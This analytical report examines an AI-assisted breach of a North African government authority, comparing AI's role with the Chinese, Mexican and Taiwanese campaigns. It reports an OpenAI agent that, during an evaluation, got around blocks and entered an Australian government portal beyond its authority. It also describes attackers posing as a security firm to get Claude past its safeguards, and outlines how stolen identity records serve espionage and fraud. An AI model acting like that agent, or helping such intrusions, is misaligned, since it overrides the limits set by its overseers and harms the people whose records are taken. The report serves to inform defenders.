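The theft of the VPN credentials is unexplained. It could have involved phishing, password-stealing malware, a leak or a purchase, and each would call for a different fix. After a phishing attack, the authority would need a stronger login process. After a malware infection, it would also have to find and clean the infected computer, or the malware would steal the replacement password too.

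Anthropic does not say whether a software flaw was involved. Someone could have used one to extract logins from the appliance, or to get from the network into the account server. If the flaw was in the appliance, changing the passwords would not have been enough to keep attackers out. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a known critical flaw, up from 32 the year before, so even an old, publicly known flaw might have worked.

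The other large gap is how long the intruder stayed. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time between an intruder's first activity and the victim's discovery of it was 14 days overall but 122 days for espionage. Criminals can be far quicker. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic describes a breach of a software company that went from first access to bulk theft in hours. An automated spying operation could plausibly fall at either end of this range.

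A long stay would also make the other questions harder to answer. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, a period that Mandiant considers too short. If the authority did the same and discovered the intruder after 122 days, the logs from the first 32 days would be gone, including the record of the intruder's first login.

### An old route

None of the steps Anthropic has disclosed on this route required a new kind of attack. Hackers were stealing VPN logins, taking over account servers and copying databases long before AI agents existed, and ordinary government guidance covers the defences against each. The undisclosed part could still have involved something new, such as a flaw in the VPN appliance that nobody else knew about, but the known facts can be explained without one.

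Kutscher held that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures, and that AI did not directly cause that year's breaches. Those cases are older than most of the activity Anthropic describes. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the security company Tenable, gives more recent evidence from several other intrusions in 2025 and 2026 in which AI agents did much of the work. It calls the agents' methods "additive, not transformative". The agents exploited weak passwords, badly configured logins and publicly known flaws, but worked through them faster and on many systems at once.

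Speed affects which of the old defences are most useful. An alarm helps only if somebody reads it before the copying ends, and copying the amount of data involved here could take minutes. A hardware key, an access tier that an account cannot cross and a hard limit on exports all work even when nobody is watching.

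## What was taken and what it can be used for

The group copied company data and 300,000 identity records from the authority. Anthropic does not list the details they contain, and no source reports that anyone has sold or published them. The harm the theft can do depends on what the records contain and whom they cover.

### Whose records they may be

Anthropic's phrase "full credential database" may refer to several separate sets of data or to a single database. A government technology authority may run the login system for online public services, where citizens sign in with their identity number and business owners file company documents. Accounts in such a system would include identity records, and the business accounts would link to the company register. If the stolen data came from such a system, the 300,000 people are users of online services, not a cross-section of the population.

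Alternatively, Anthropic may have used "credential" to include identity cards, as specialists in digital identity often do. The company has published nothing that shows which explanation is correct.

The number of records fits user accounts fairly well. Among the five countries along the coast from Morocco to Egypt, 300,000 records would cover between about 4% of the people in Libya, which has the smallest population at roughly 7.5 million, and less than 0.3% of those in Egypt, which has the largest at well over 100 million. These percentages show the range and don't indicate which country was breached. A full population register in any of the five would hold millions of records. However, the group may have copied only part of a larger register.

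The company data may expose people too, because a register normally names each company's managers. If 500,000 companies have an average of 1.2 managers each, and each manager runs an average of 1.5 companies, the register names 400,000 people. Some of them may also be among the 300,000, but the total number affected could be well above the figure in the headlines.

### What the records probably contain

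An identity record in the region usually includes a person's full name, date and place of birth and national identity number, often with an address and a photograph. In Egypt, the 14-digit number itself encodes the holder's date of birth, sex and governorate of birth.

Much of a company register is public. Anyone can usually look up a company's name, legal form, registered office and managers, sometimes for a small fee. A government's internal records may hold more. The best-documented regional example is the data that hackers took from Morocco's social security fund, the CNSS, and published in April 2025. The security firm Resecurity obtained the files, and its *Cybercriminals Attacked National Social Security Fund of Morocco* lists their fields.

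| Detail about a company | In a public company register | In the CNSS files |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Yes | Yes |
| Registered office and legal form | Yes | Not listed |
| Name of a manager or administrator | Usually | Yes |
| That person's identity card number | Sometimes | Yes |
| That person's email address and phone number | Rarely | Yes |
| Bank account details | No | Yes |

The CNSS files had fields for individuals' names, identity card numbers, passport numbers and employers. The authority's data may be less sensitive, because a commercial register has less reason to store bank details than a social security fund, which needs them to collect contributions and pay benefits.

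Public details also become more useful in bulk. A visitor to a register's website typically looks up one company and sees who manages it. Someone with a copy of the whole register can start from a person and find every company that person manages, or list all the companies at one address. Searching the copy also leaves no trace in the register's logs.

### Espionage

A foreign intelligence service could combine the identity records with the company register. Suppose it wants influence over a port contract, and a ministry's website names the official in charge, Samira. Her identity record gives her date of birth and address, which distinguish her from other people with the same name. The company register shows that somebody with her surname and address manages a firm that bids for port work. The service has found a possible conflict of interest, and it knows enough about the family business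 to write a message that her relative would probably answer.

GTG-20006 worked in a similar way in its hotel campaign, where, Anthropic reports, it combined guest information from hotel management systems with data from the guests' own devices to choose further targets. If both sets of records contain identity numbers, ordinary database software can match them in minutes without AI. A language model would help more where the numbers are missing, because the same Arabic name can have several spellings in Latin letters. The model could also write the message to Samira's relative in fluent French or Arabic.

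The identity records may be of little use for finding a particular official. If they were a random sample of the population, they would have about a 4% chance of including Samira in a country the size of Libya and under 0.3% in one the size of Egypt. The chance would be higher if the records belong to users of online government services, who probably include many civil servants and business owners. The company data has no such gap if the register is complete, so it may be more valuable to a spy. But registers are better at showing who manages a company than who really owns it, since an owner can put a relative or an employee in charge on paper.

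### Crime

Criminals would be more interested in the identity records. The simplest use is to impersonate a bank or government office by phone or email. A caller who knows someone's full name, identity number and address sounds credible, and may persuade that person to hand over a password or approve a payment. Resecurity warns that fraudsters use this kind of data to steal from online bank accounts.

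A criminal can also impersonate the victim to a business. Many countries require an identity document to register a SIM card. If a shop checks only that the name and number match, a fraudster can register a phone in the victim's name, and the police may later trace the fraudster's calls to the victim. A fraudster can also take out a small online loan in the victim's name, and the lender will then pursue the victim for the money. Both frauds are much harder if the business checks a fingerprint, the customer's face or the chip in the card.

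Anthropic's report describes how a different group of hackers, suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, used comparable data. They stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers, and posted it on a public website to press the victim for a ransom. One of them also ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. The shop's software made several stolen French datasets searchable, including one with about 400,000 records from a telecoms company, with bank account numbers.

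A spy service has good reason not to publish or sell the data, since publishing it would warn the authority and the people in the records, and selling it would create witnesses. Quiet use by a spy service would probably harm the people affected less than fraud would, but they would also find it much harder to notice.

### Why an identity number is harder to replace than a password

People can quickly make a stolen password useless by changing it, but a national identity number often stays with them for life. Banks, employers, tax offices, hospitals and courts all file records under that number. A replacement card may have a new expiry date but the same identity number, and the holder's date of birth doesn't change.

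Even if a government assigned new numbers, every institution would have to link each old number to its replacement, and a fraudster could keep using the old one at any institution that had not yet made the change. Replacing 300,000 numbers at a rate of 1,000 a day would also take 300 working days, which is more than a year. Resecurity says that replacing the Moroccan victims' documents is "not always practical or technically feasible".

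The more practical remedy is for banks, phone shops and government offices to stop accepting knowledge of an identity number as proof of who someone is. The number is useful for telling apart people with the same name, but it makes a bad password because its holder has to give it to so many organisations.

### The breach of Morocco's social security fund in 2025

Jabaroot, a hacker or group that presents itself as pro-Algerian, published data from the CNSS, Morocco's social security fund, on 8 April 2025. The fund administers pensions and insurance benefits for millions of private-sector workers, according to Associated Press' *Hackers breach Morocco's social security database in an unprecedented cyberattack*. *Data leak on Moroccan institutions increases political tensions with Algeria*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports that the leak contained more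 than 53,000 files covering nearly half a million companies and nearly 2 million employees. According to the notice, most of the data seems to have been unencrypted on the servers.

Resecurity gives the number of employees as 1,996,026, about half of the 3.9 million in the fund's system. It also says that more than 40,000 companies report to the fund, and Biometric Update's *Sensitive PII of millions leaked in historic Moroccan data breach* repeats that figure. The figure seems to be missing a zero, because Security Affairs' *National Social Security Fund of Morocco Suffers Data Breach* has the same passage with more than 400,000.

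The number of companies is close to Anthropic's figure for the authority, but this is not evidence that the authority is Moroccan. The CNSS is a social security fund, not a technology authority. Its data appeared online eight months before the period Anthropic's cases cover, and Jabaroot, not a Russian group, claimed the theft.

The CNSS admitted the leak but said the documents were "often false, inaccurate or truncated" (quoted in Faouzi, 2025, *CNSS*). Morocco's data protection regulator, the CNDP, also found that some were falsified or altered (MCG24, *The CNDP warns about the risks associated with personal data leaks*). However, Resecurity asked its customers to check their own entries, and they confirmed that the data was valid. Both accounts can be true, since a largely genuine leak can contain some forged documents.

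The clearest harm was the loss of privacy. The files showed what people earned, including unverified figures for executives of state-owned companies and staff of the Israeli liaison office in Rabat. Jabaroot released the data for free, so it spread quickly. *Massive Private Data Breach* (Faquihi and Oubachir, 2025) cites an estimate from the Facebook page Moroccan Hackers that more than 28,000 people had downloaded the files by 10 April. That estimate is hard to check, but even a few hundred copies would have been too many to recall.

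The amount of fraud that followed is unknown. Biometric Update reports that experts considered identity theft and financial fraud highly likely, but gives no confirmed cases. MCG24's *The CNSS Issues Warning About a New Email Scam Campaign* describes fraudulent emails in the fund's name that asked for identity card numbers and bank details. The fund did not link the emails to the leak, and it had warned about similar impersonators almost two years before the breach. Such scams would have continued anyway, so it is hard to tell how many more the leak caused.

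The CNSS opened an internal investigation, notified the judicial authorities and warned that anyone who shared the leaked data could face legal consequences. The CNDP offered to investigate complaints. The government waited for an audit by the national cybersecurity directorate, and one member of the government hoped it would "separate fact from fiction". In September 2025, the fund invited bids for security and modernisation work worth 40 million dirhams ($4.4 million). *Morocco's CNSS Launches $4.4M Cybersecurity Upgrade Following Major Data Breaches* (Njoya, 2025) mentions reports of a second intrusion that month.

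Two experts cited in Yabiladi's *Could the cyberattack on Moroccan social security fund CNSS lead to sanctions?* thought the fund could face civil, administrative or even criminal penalties. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, a legal guide, the maximum fine under Morocco's data protection law is only 600,000 dirhams, which is about 0.3 dirhams for each employee in the leak. The law also allows prison terms of up to four years, but according to the guide, Morocco had no major privacy case law as of March 2026.

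### The disputed leak of August 2026

On 24 and 25 August 2026, Jabaroot published lists of about 70,000 people it described as Moroccan security and intelligence staff. The North Africa Post's *Moroccan police, domestic intelligence deny system hack* (2026) says the lists included bank details, identity document references, and dates of birth and recruitment.

Morocco's police and domestic intelligence agencies denied any intrusion. Faouzi (2026), in *Morocco’s Security Pole Denies Any Database Breach, Points to Old Insurance Data*, quotes them as saying the data was "old data" from insurance companies and medical and social coverage organisations. The agencies also said forged documents and doctored photographs were circulating. Some showed uniforms and ranks that do not exist in Morocco, according to allAfrica's *Le Royaume dément toute intrusion dans ses bases de données de sécurité*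 (2026).

The lists may be real despite the denial. Former Moroccan intelligence staff judged them at least partly authentic, according to *Les données de 70 000 policiers et agents du renseignement divulguées* (2026), a Radio France Internationale story on allAfrica. The story also cites the Moroccan news site Médias24, which considered the leak a compilation of data that hackers had already stolen. No independent technical investigation has surfaced, and both sides have an interest in promoting their own version. But the simplest explanation that fits all these accounts is that much of the data was real and came from older thefts at other organisations.

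Someone with several stolen files needs little skill to make old data look like a new breach. They can match the files by identity number, keep only the people with a certain employer and publish the result under a new title. This can still do new harm, because a list of 70,000 alleged security staff is far more dangerous to them than the same names scattered among millions of insurance customers. It also suggests that a spy service could find police officers through their insurers' records without breaking into a police network.

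A claimed leak is weaker evidence when nobody has examined the files. In May 2026, Jabaroot claimed to have published more than 695,000 records from Morocco's online service for requesting civil status documents. *Jabaroot Claims Leak of 695K Watiqa.ma Civil Document Records in Morocco* (Moho Amer, 2026) calls the breach "alleged" and attributes the report to Dark Web Informer, an outlet that follows such claims.

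No leak of the authority's data has appeared so far, but one still could. The CNSS archive had timestamps from 29 November 2024, more than four months before Jabaroot published it, so the hackers may have held the data all that time. If a file of North African identity records appeared, its title would not establish where it came from. Investigators would have to compare it with older leaks and look for records too recent to have come from them. They would also need to know which fields the authority stored and when the group copied the data, and Anthropic has published neither.

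## How much of the work AI did, compared with other breaches

Hackers can use AI for anything from occasional advice to running most of an intrusion, and news stories often use the same label for all of it. In December 2026, for example, Canada confirmed a breach of its export permit system. The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Canada's Military Export Permit System in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (2026) links it to suspected AI-assisted attacks on federal networks. Readers cannot tell from the term "AI-assisted" whether AI wrote one phishing email or ran the whole break-in.

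### A scale of AI involvement

A spy who is already inside a ministry's network and wants its staff records could use AI in four ways, each of which leaves less for the spy to do.

| AI's role | What AI does | What the spy does |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Explains what kind of server usually holds staff records | Searches the network and copies the files |
| Writes tools | Writes a program that lists the servers | Runs the program and acts on the results |
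| Runs steps under direction | Searches the servers the spy points to and reports back | Decides each next step |
| Chooses and runs steps with little direction | Finds the records, tries another route if one fails, and copies them | Sets the goal and reviews the results |

Anthropic uses a similar scale in its September report. At the low end, hackers used Claude as an engineering assistant for making malware and phishing kits. At the high end, groups of agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little human input. Anthropic places GTG-20006 between the two. That group had Claude run commands and copy data while a person made each targeting decision.

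One operation can be at several points on the scale. GTG-20006 directed its intrusions, but some of its scheduled jobs ran with nobody involved.

### Where the North African breach belongs

The best guess is that AI carried out steps of the breach at the authority under human direction. To get from a VPN login to the central account server, an attacker usually has to run commands, collect more credentials and move between machines. Anthropic says the group used AI for this kind of work in parts of its intrusions.

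Anthropic also knows the order of the steps and the number of records. It probably learned both from the group's sessions with Claude, which suggests that Claude played some part. But a hacker could have broken in by hand, then revealed the same facts by giving Claude the stolen files to sort. An agent could also have done almost everything after the first login.

Nobody can calculate what percentage of the work AI did, because Anthropic has published neither the amount AI did nor the total, and it may not know the total. If Claude ran 300 commands in the authority's network, for example, its share would be 100% if the hackers typed none themselves and 25% if they typed 900, but Anthropic might not have seen those 900.

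AI's measured share of the work also depends on whether one counts commands or decisions. Choosing the victim and approving the theft are only two decisions, but they matter more than most of the 300 commands.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

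"Tactical" work excludes choosing the targets, which people did. Anthropic based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests to Claude. At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second, much too fast for a person to type. The amount of data going into Claude also differed greatly from the amount of text coming out, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was analysing stolen data rather than explaining things to a human reader.

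This is good evidence of automation, but it does not show how much time the hackers spent working outside Claude, for example on the software they had to build to split each attack into small tasks and track the results. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own models.

People also approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen logins on other systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gives rough times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review.

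In these examples, the person accounts for between 1% and 14% of the combined time spent by Claude and the person. Anthropic puts the human share of effort across the campaign at 10% to 20%. The two ranges are compatible because time and effort are different measures, but they show how much any such figure can vary depending on what is measured.

Claude also reported logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

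### The Mexican government breaches

Hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The security company Gambit Security estimated that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...*.

This figure is easier to interpret than Anthropic's because Gambit also published counts. The attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, or about five per prompt. Over two and a half months, that is about 13 prompts a day. Somebody was giving instructions regularly, so the operation fits "runs steps under direction" better than the top of the scale. Claude's 75% is not far below the 80 to 90% in the Chinese campaign, but a human seems to have been much more closely involved here.

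The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mainly to interpret the stolen data. A 17,550-line program sent data from 305 servers to the model and produced 2,597 reports, which the attacker then gave to Claude. The 75% figure covers only the hands-on part of the intrusion, so AI's share of all the work may have been higher.

Live Science describes a small group behind the Mexican government breach, while Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026) refers to one person, who combined manual techniques with AI. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million records must include duplicates, businesses or people who have died.

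Of the cases with published figures, this case most resembles the North African breach in the kind of data at stake, since the attacker took identity and registry records from government bodies. Similar counts of prompts and commands from the North African breach would remove much of the uncertainty about AI's role in it.

### The July 2026 campaign in Asia

The most detailed evidence comes from an attack on an Asian government in early July 2026. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Israeli security company Dream recovered 1,395 files that the attackers' system had generated during the operation. Dream did not name the country, but other reports identified it as Taiwan, whose Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack.

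Over four days, the system launched 12 waves of attacks with up to eight agents working in parallel. It got into 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) adds that 84 of the 85 accounts also gave access to other internal systems.

The recovered files record how the system chose its next steps. It scored possible routes by their chance of success and concentrated on the most promising. When a route failed, it searched public security research for alternatives. It also rechecked its findings and threw out seven false ones, including a supposed flaw that was really a mail server timing out. Claude's false findings had been a serious problem for the Chinese group ten months earlier, and these attackers seem to have found at least a partial solution.

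People still did important work. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, Dream said that a system like this takes more than running a model and needs careful adjustment to its task. Tenable quotes Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, as saying that humans chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework. Surace and Tenable both prefer "near-autonomous" to "autonomous".

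Taiwan's ministry described even less autonomy. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN story, quotes its statement that the hackers used a "hybrid approach", combining conventional operations with AI agents. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) also quotes the ministry as saying that the affected bodies "handled" the incident. Tenable writes that the ministry confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack, but that goes beyond the ministry's quoted statements.

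The ministry had a reason to make the attack sound ordinary and under control, and Dream had a reason to make it sound new. But their descriptions could both be true if people prepared the operation and agents then carried out most of it.

In all three campaigns, the attackers got around safeguards in the AI models they used.

| Case | Source of the estimate | Evidence | AI's measured share | Place on the scale |
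|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Its own records of Claude use | 80–90% of tactical work | Little direction between human approvals |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Gambit | Prompts and commands | About 75% of remote activity | Runs steps under direction |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Dream | 1,395 recovered files | No percentage reported | Chooses and runs steps with little direction |
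| North African authority | Anthropic | Not published | None | Probably runs steps under direction |

The two percentages are not directly comparable because Anthropic estimated AI's share of the work from the speed and volume of requests, while Gambit reported AI's share of remote activity.

### The Australian case, where there was no attacker

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system although nobody had asked it to break in. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its models looked up answers to questions about Australia. According to Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), the agent was researching healthcare spending when it got around blocks and entered areas it had no authority to access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it accessed public and non-public files and wrote files into the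 system.

The system was a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* calls its contents non-sensitive, and Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

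OpenAI learned of the incident only in August, while reviewing its models' past activity. It notified the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and the responsible minister heard about it five days later. Albanese made the case public on 23 September.

The scale assumes an attacker who delegates work to AI, so this case does not fit on it. A person set the agent's task, but the task was to find statistics. The agent was more independent than the agents in Taiwan, at least in the sense that no human wanted the break-in. Yet it did far less damage than GTG-20006 did in North Africa, where humans directed the work more closely.

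### Competing claims to be the first

Albanese said his government knew of no precedent for an AI breach of a government system. Six weeks earlier, Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, had called the Taiwanese case the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. In November 2025, Anthropic had already described its Chinese case as the first documented one in which AI agents got into confirmed high-value targets, including government agencies.

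These claims conflict only if "AI hack" means the same thing in each. Anthropic's case is the earliest of the three if the definition allows human approval at key points. The Taiwanese claim requires a definition in which agents chose most of the steps. Albanese's claim can be true only of a break-in without a human attacker, because the Chinese, Mexican and Taiwanese cases were all public before he spoke.

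There are competing cases for even the narrower claims. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the security firm Hunt.io found an attacker's server with AI agent logs and evidence of access to several of the ministry's systems. Risky Bulletin's *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops* treats the Thai and Taiwanese breaches as parts of one campaign. If that is right, Taiwan may not have been the first government breached in that campaign.

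The claim that Australia was the first such case has a similar weakness. Gibson (2026) writes in *More rogue AI attacks reported* that OpenAI confirmed its agents had also infiltrated websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The claim is true only if all of those infiltrations came later.

The agent entered the Australian portal in June, before the attack on Taiwan, but the public heard about the Taiwanese attack first. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that the Taiwanese attack was "the first one we've heard about". The date of the North African breach is not public, so its place in the sequence is unknown. Anthropic does not claim that it was a first of any kind.

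### Are fully automated attacks already happening?

In the Institute for Security Studies article, Allen quotes Justin Hornsby, chief information officer of a company called Alpha Group, as saying that "we are not seeing fully automated attacks quite yet". Hornsby added that such attacks could happen.

Hornsby is right if "fully automated" means that no person chooses the victim, sets the goal or uses the results. People did at least some of this in each of the three campaigns above. Anthropic also found that the hackers in its September report were still heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole.

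But most people would probably call an attack fully automated if software carried it out from the first scan to the theft, even if a person chose the victim. By that definition, the statement was doubtful when Allen's article appeared on 13 October. Dream had described the Taiwanese campaign two months earlier. Anthropic's September report, the subject of the article, describes agents that carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and theft for hours or days with minimal supervision.

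A week after Allen's article, TechCentral's *This is what an AI-run hacking spree looks like* (2026) reported that agents had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is less than $50 per company. At that price, an attacker has little need to choose victims carefully, so this remaining human decision may not limit the number of attacks much.

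A government should therefore not take Hornsby's statement as a sign that it has time to spare.

### What sceptics dispute

Most of this evidence comes from companies that can use alarming accounts of AI attacks as advertising. Anthropic's 2025 report urges security teams to try AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI that they could use. Dream works with governments, and Gambit and Tenable also sell security products. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% because the company has not published the records behind it.

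The evidence from Taiwan is harder to dismiss. Dream worked from files generated during the attack, and the ministry says its own monitoring units had noticed unusual activity in July, before Dream published anything. Two separate sources therefore indicate that an intrusion took place. However, the public evidence for how autonomously the AI acted still depends mainly on Dream's reading of the files. Tenable notes that no other company has published a technical analysis of them.

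Logs written by an AI system can also record a success when a login doesn't work, as Claude's sometimes did in the Chinese campaign. The attackers' logs are most convincing where the victim's logs match them. Neither set of logs from the North African breach is public.

The other common objection is that the techniques are old, which is true of the disclosed steps in the breach of the authority. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that the agents in Taiwan relied on known weaknesses, not novel exploits. Anthropic says the same of its own cases but holds that AI has made such attacks faster and cheaper.

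Agents can work quickly during an attack. In one of the criminal cases Anthropic reported, a hacker took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate extortion case that Tenable describes, an agent worked out why a step had failed and issued a correction within 31 seconds.

But simple scripts could quickly test predictable passwords on thousands of accounts long before language models existed, so the 85 accounts in Taiwan are not in themselves evidence of a new ability. The agents' main advantage is in the work between such steps, like understanding an unfamiliar system or finding out why something failed.

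Suppose an attack involves 40 points at which somebody has to read a result and decide what to try next. A person who needs 30 minutes for each decision would take 20 hours in total, while an agent that needs 30 seconds would take 20 minutes. Both attacks can use the same techniques, but defenders have much less time to react to the agent's.

### Uplift

AI can do a large share of the work in a breach without having a large effect on the outcome. Anthropic calls this effect "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm a group caused with AI than it would have caused without it. The company looks at gains in speed, scale and depth.

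Measuring uplift requires estimating what attackers would have achieved without AI. Suppose a group breaks into 20 organisations in a year with AI doing 80% of the work. AI added 2 break-ins if the group could have managed 18 without it, but 16 if the group could have managed only 4, even though AI's share of the work is 80% in both cases.

The two measures can also differ in the other direction. A hacker might do nearly everything by hand but be unable to complete the breach without AI's help in getting past one obstacle.

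Researchers can estimate how much difference AI made by comparing a group's results before and after it adopted AI, or by comparing it with similar groups that did not. Both methods are unreliable, because groups also change their targets and staff, and victims discover only some of the breaches. An experiment could make a fairer comparison by having comparable teams attack the same practice network, with only half of them using AI, but the results might not apply to a real ministry's network.

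Anthropic writes that campaigns like GTG-20006's would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but it does not say how many or how it reached that judgement. It also chose the "most notable and novel" cases it had found, so they are a poor guide to how much AI helps a typical hacker.

In the North African breach, AI may have done little more than save the hackers some time. If GTG-20006 is part of Midnight Blizzard, it belongs to an organisation that broke into US government departments in 2020, before AI agents of this kind existed. Hackers with that experience would not have needed AI to use a stolen VPN login and take over an account server.

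AI could also account for the entire breach, even if a person typed most of the commands. The group may have attacked such an unusual target only because agents reduced the effort needed, in which case the theft would not have happened without AI.

The answer also depends on whether "without AI" means without Claude or without any AI. If Anthropic had blocked the group earlier, the hackers could have switched to another company's model or to freely available tools like those used against Taiwan. The uplift from Claude may therefore be smaller than the uplift from AI in general. To estimate either one in this breach, Anthropic would need to know whether the hackers had planned to attack the authority before they had agents to do the work.

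## How the operation was stopped, and who was told

Anthropic lists GTG-20006 among the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The group had probably copied the authority's data before the disruption, and closing an account could not undo that. No public source shows whether anyone warned the authority.

### What Anthropic can see

Claude runs on remote servers, even when a hacker uses it as an agent. It sends commands to the hacker's computer, which runs them and returns the output so that Claude can choose the next step. Anthropic can therefore record the hacker's instructions, Claude's commands and much of what comes back from the victim's network.

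Claude does not necessarily see the stolen files. If a command copies a database straight to the hackers' server, Claude may receive only a line giving the number of records copied. Anthropic's figures for the authority could come from such a line, which would explain why Anthropic gives counts but does not list the details in the records.

Figures from a hacker's tools can be wrong. In a case about election manipulation in Malaysia, Anthropic cautioned that it could not verify the millions of views and likes recorded on the operator's own dashboard. Anthropic gives no such caution about the North African figures. It may have had better evidence for them, or left the point out of a very short account.

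The company also has data about accounts, such as email addresses, payment details and IP addresses. It linked one reseller of Claude access to a network of banned accounts because both used the same intermediary servers. In another case, Iranian propaganda workers tried to hide by using VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their employers in conversations with Claude.

Anthropic cannot see commands that a hacker types by hand, work done with other companies' models, or what happens to the data later. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it, so Anthropic's data probably understates what they do. GTG-20006, a suspected state espionage group, is a partial counterexample because it used a monitored American model for much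 of its work, though it may have done its most sensitive work elsewhere.

Even Claude's own records can be incomplete, because some services offer "zero data retention", meaning they do not keep the content of requests. Anthropic found that a platform for virologists had used such a service to hide what its customers were doing. According to Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable model so that it can look for misuse. That rule would not have helped here, because Anthropic found no use of Fable in its hacking cases.

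### How Anthropic finds hackers

Anthropic does not explain how it found GTG-20006, but it has described its general method. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They rejected the more traditional method of multiplying the three scores because Anthropic often has evidence for some but not others. For example, it may see somebody build working malware without seeing any victim. Scores of 30, 25 and 0 would add up to 55, but multiplying them would give 0 and make the account look harmless.

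Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. GTG-20006 also used AI for this, so it should have been among the easier groups to recognise as dangerous. However, Guru and colleagues warn that the highest-risk users often look ordinary in the number and type of techniques they use. They differ in how they connect the steps of an attack, which is harder to detect from any one request.

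Some of Anthropic's investigations started with outside tips. One from OpenAI, about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban, led to the Kenyan tweet campaign, and one from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led to the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Microsoft, Google and ReliaQuest were following GTG-20006's hotel campaign by the summer of 2026, so a tip could also have started this investigation.

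### What the company did

Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That qualifier seems to apply only to the sharing, so it is unclear whether the company told any authorities about this group.

"Disrupted" can mean different things. In its chapter on weapons, Anthropic uses the word to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor, which shut down the whole operation. In the Mali case, it banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the platform kept running. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) explains that the platform used local models on its owner's premises. In the Institute for Security Studies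 article, Allen writes that Anthropic says it disrupted "most of these campaigns", which is more cautious than the company's own summary.

Anthropic does not say how many GTG-20006 accounts it banned, give a date, or describe the safeguards it changed. Microsoft thanked Anthropic in July's hotel report, so Anthropic had shared some information about the group before September. That does not show that anyone passed on information about North Africa.

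Anthropic also published technical indicators for the group, which are traces, such as a server's address or a malicious file's fingerprint, that defenders can search for in their own systems. Martin notes that similar reports from OpenAI do not include them, but also that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. If one of the addresses appeared in the authority's VPN logs, its staff would have much better evidence than a description of an unnamed victim. But they would need a reason to check the logs, and the group could have used a different server for this intrusion.

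Blocking individual requests could have helped more than a ban, because a block can stop a theft in progress, while a ban that follows an investigation may come weeks later. According to Guru and colleagues, by June 2026 Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that detect and block activities such as mass data theft in real time. The group may have stolen the authority's data before these safeguards existed, used a model without them, or copied the data without Claude.

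It may also have made the copying look legitimate. Database administrators export large amounts of data for good reasons, and hackers can lie about their jobs. Anthropic reported that in the Chinese campaign of 2025, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a security firm and was doing defensive testing. A stricter block would catch more of these lies but also stop more honest users. Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that Fable's safeguards interrupted routine work by security professionals.

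### What a ban leaves in place

Closing an account stops the hackers from sending requests through it but does not remove them from a victim's network. If GTG-20006's scheduled jobs were ordinary scripts that Claude had helped to write, they could have kept running after Anthropic closed the accounts. The victim or its cloud provider has to stop such scripts, so someone has to tell one of them about the breach.

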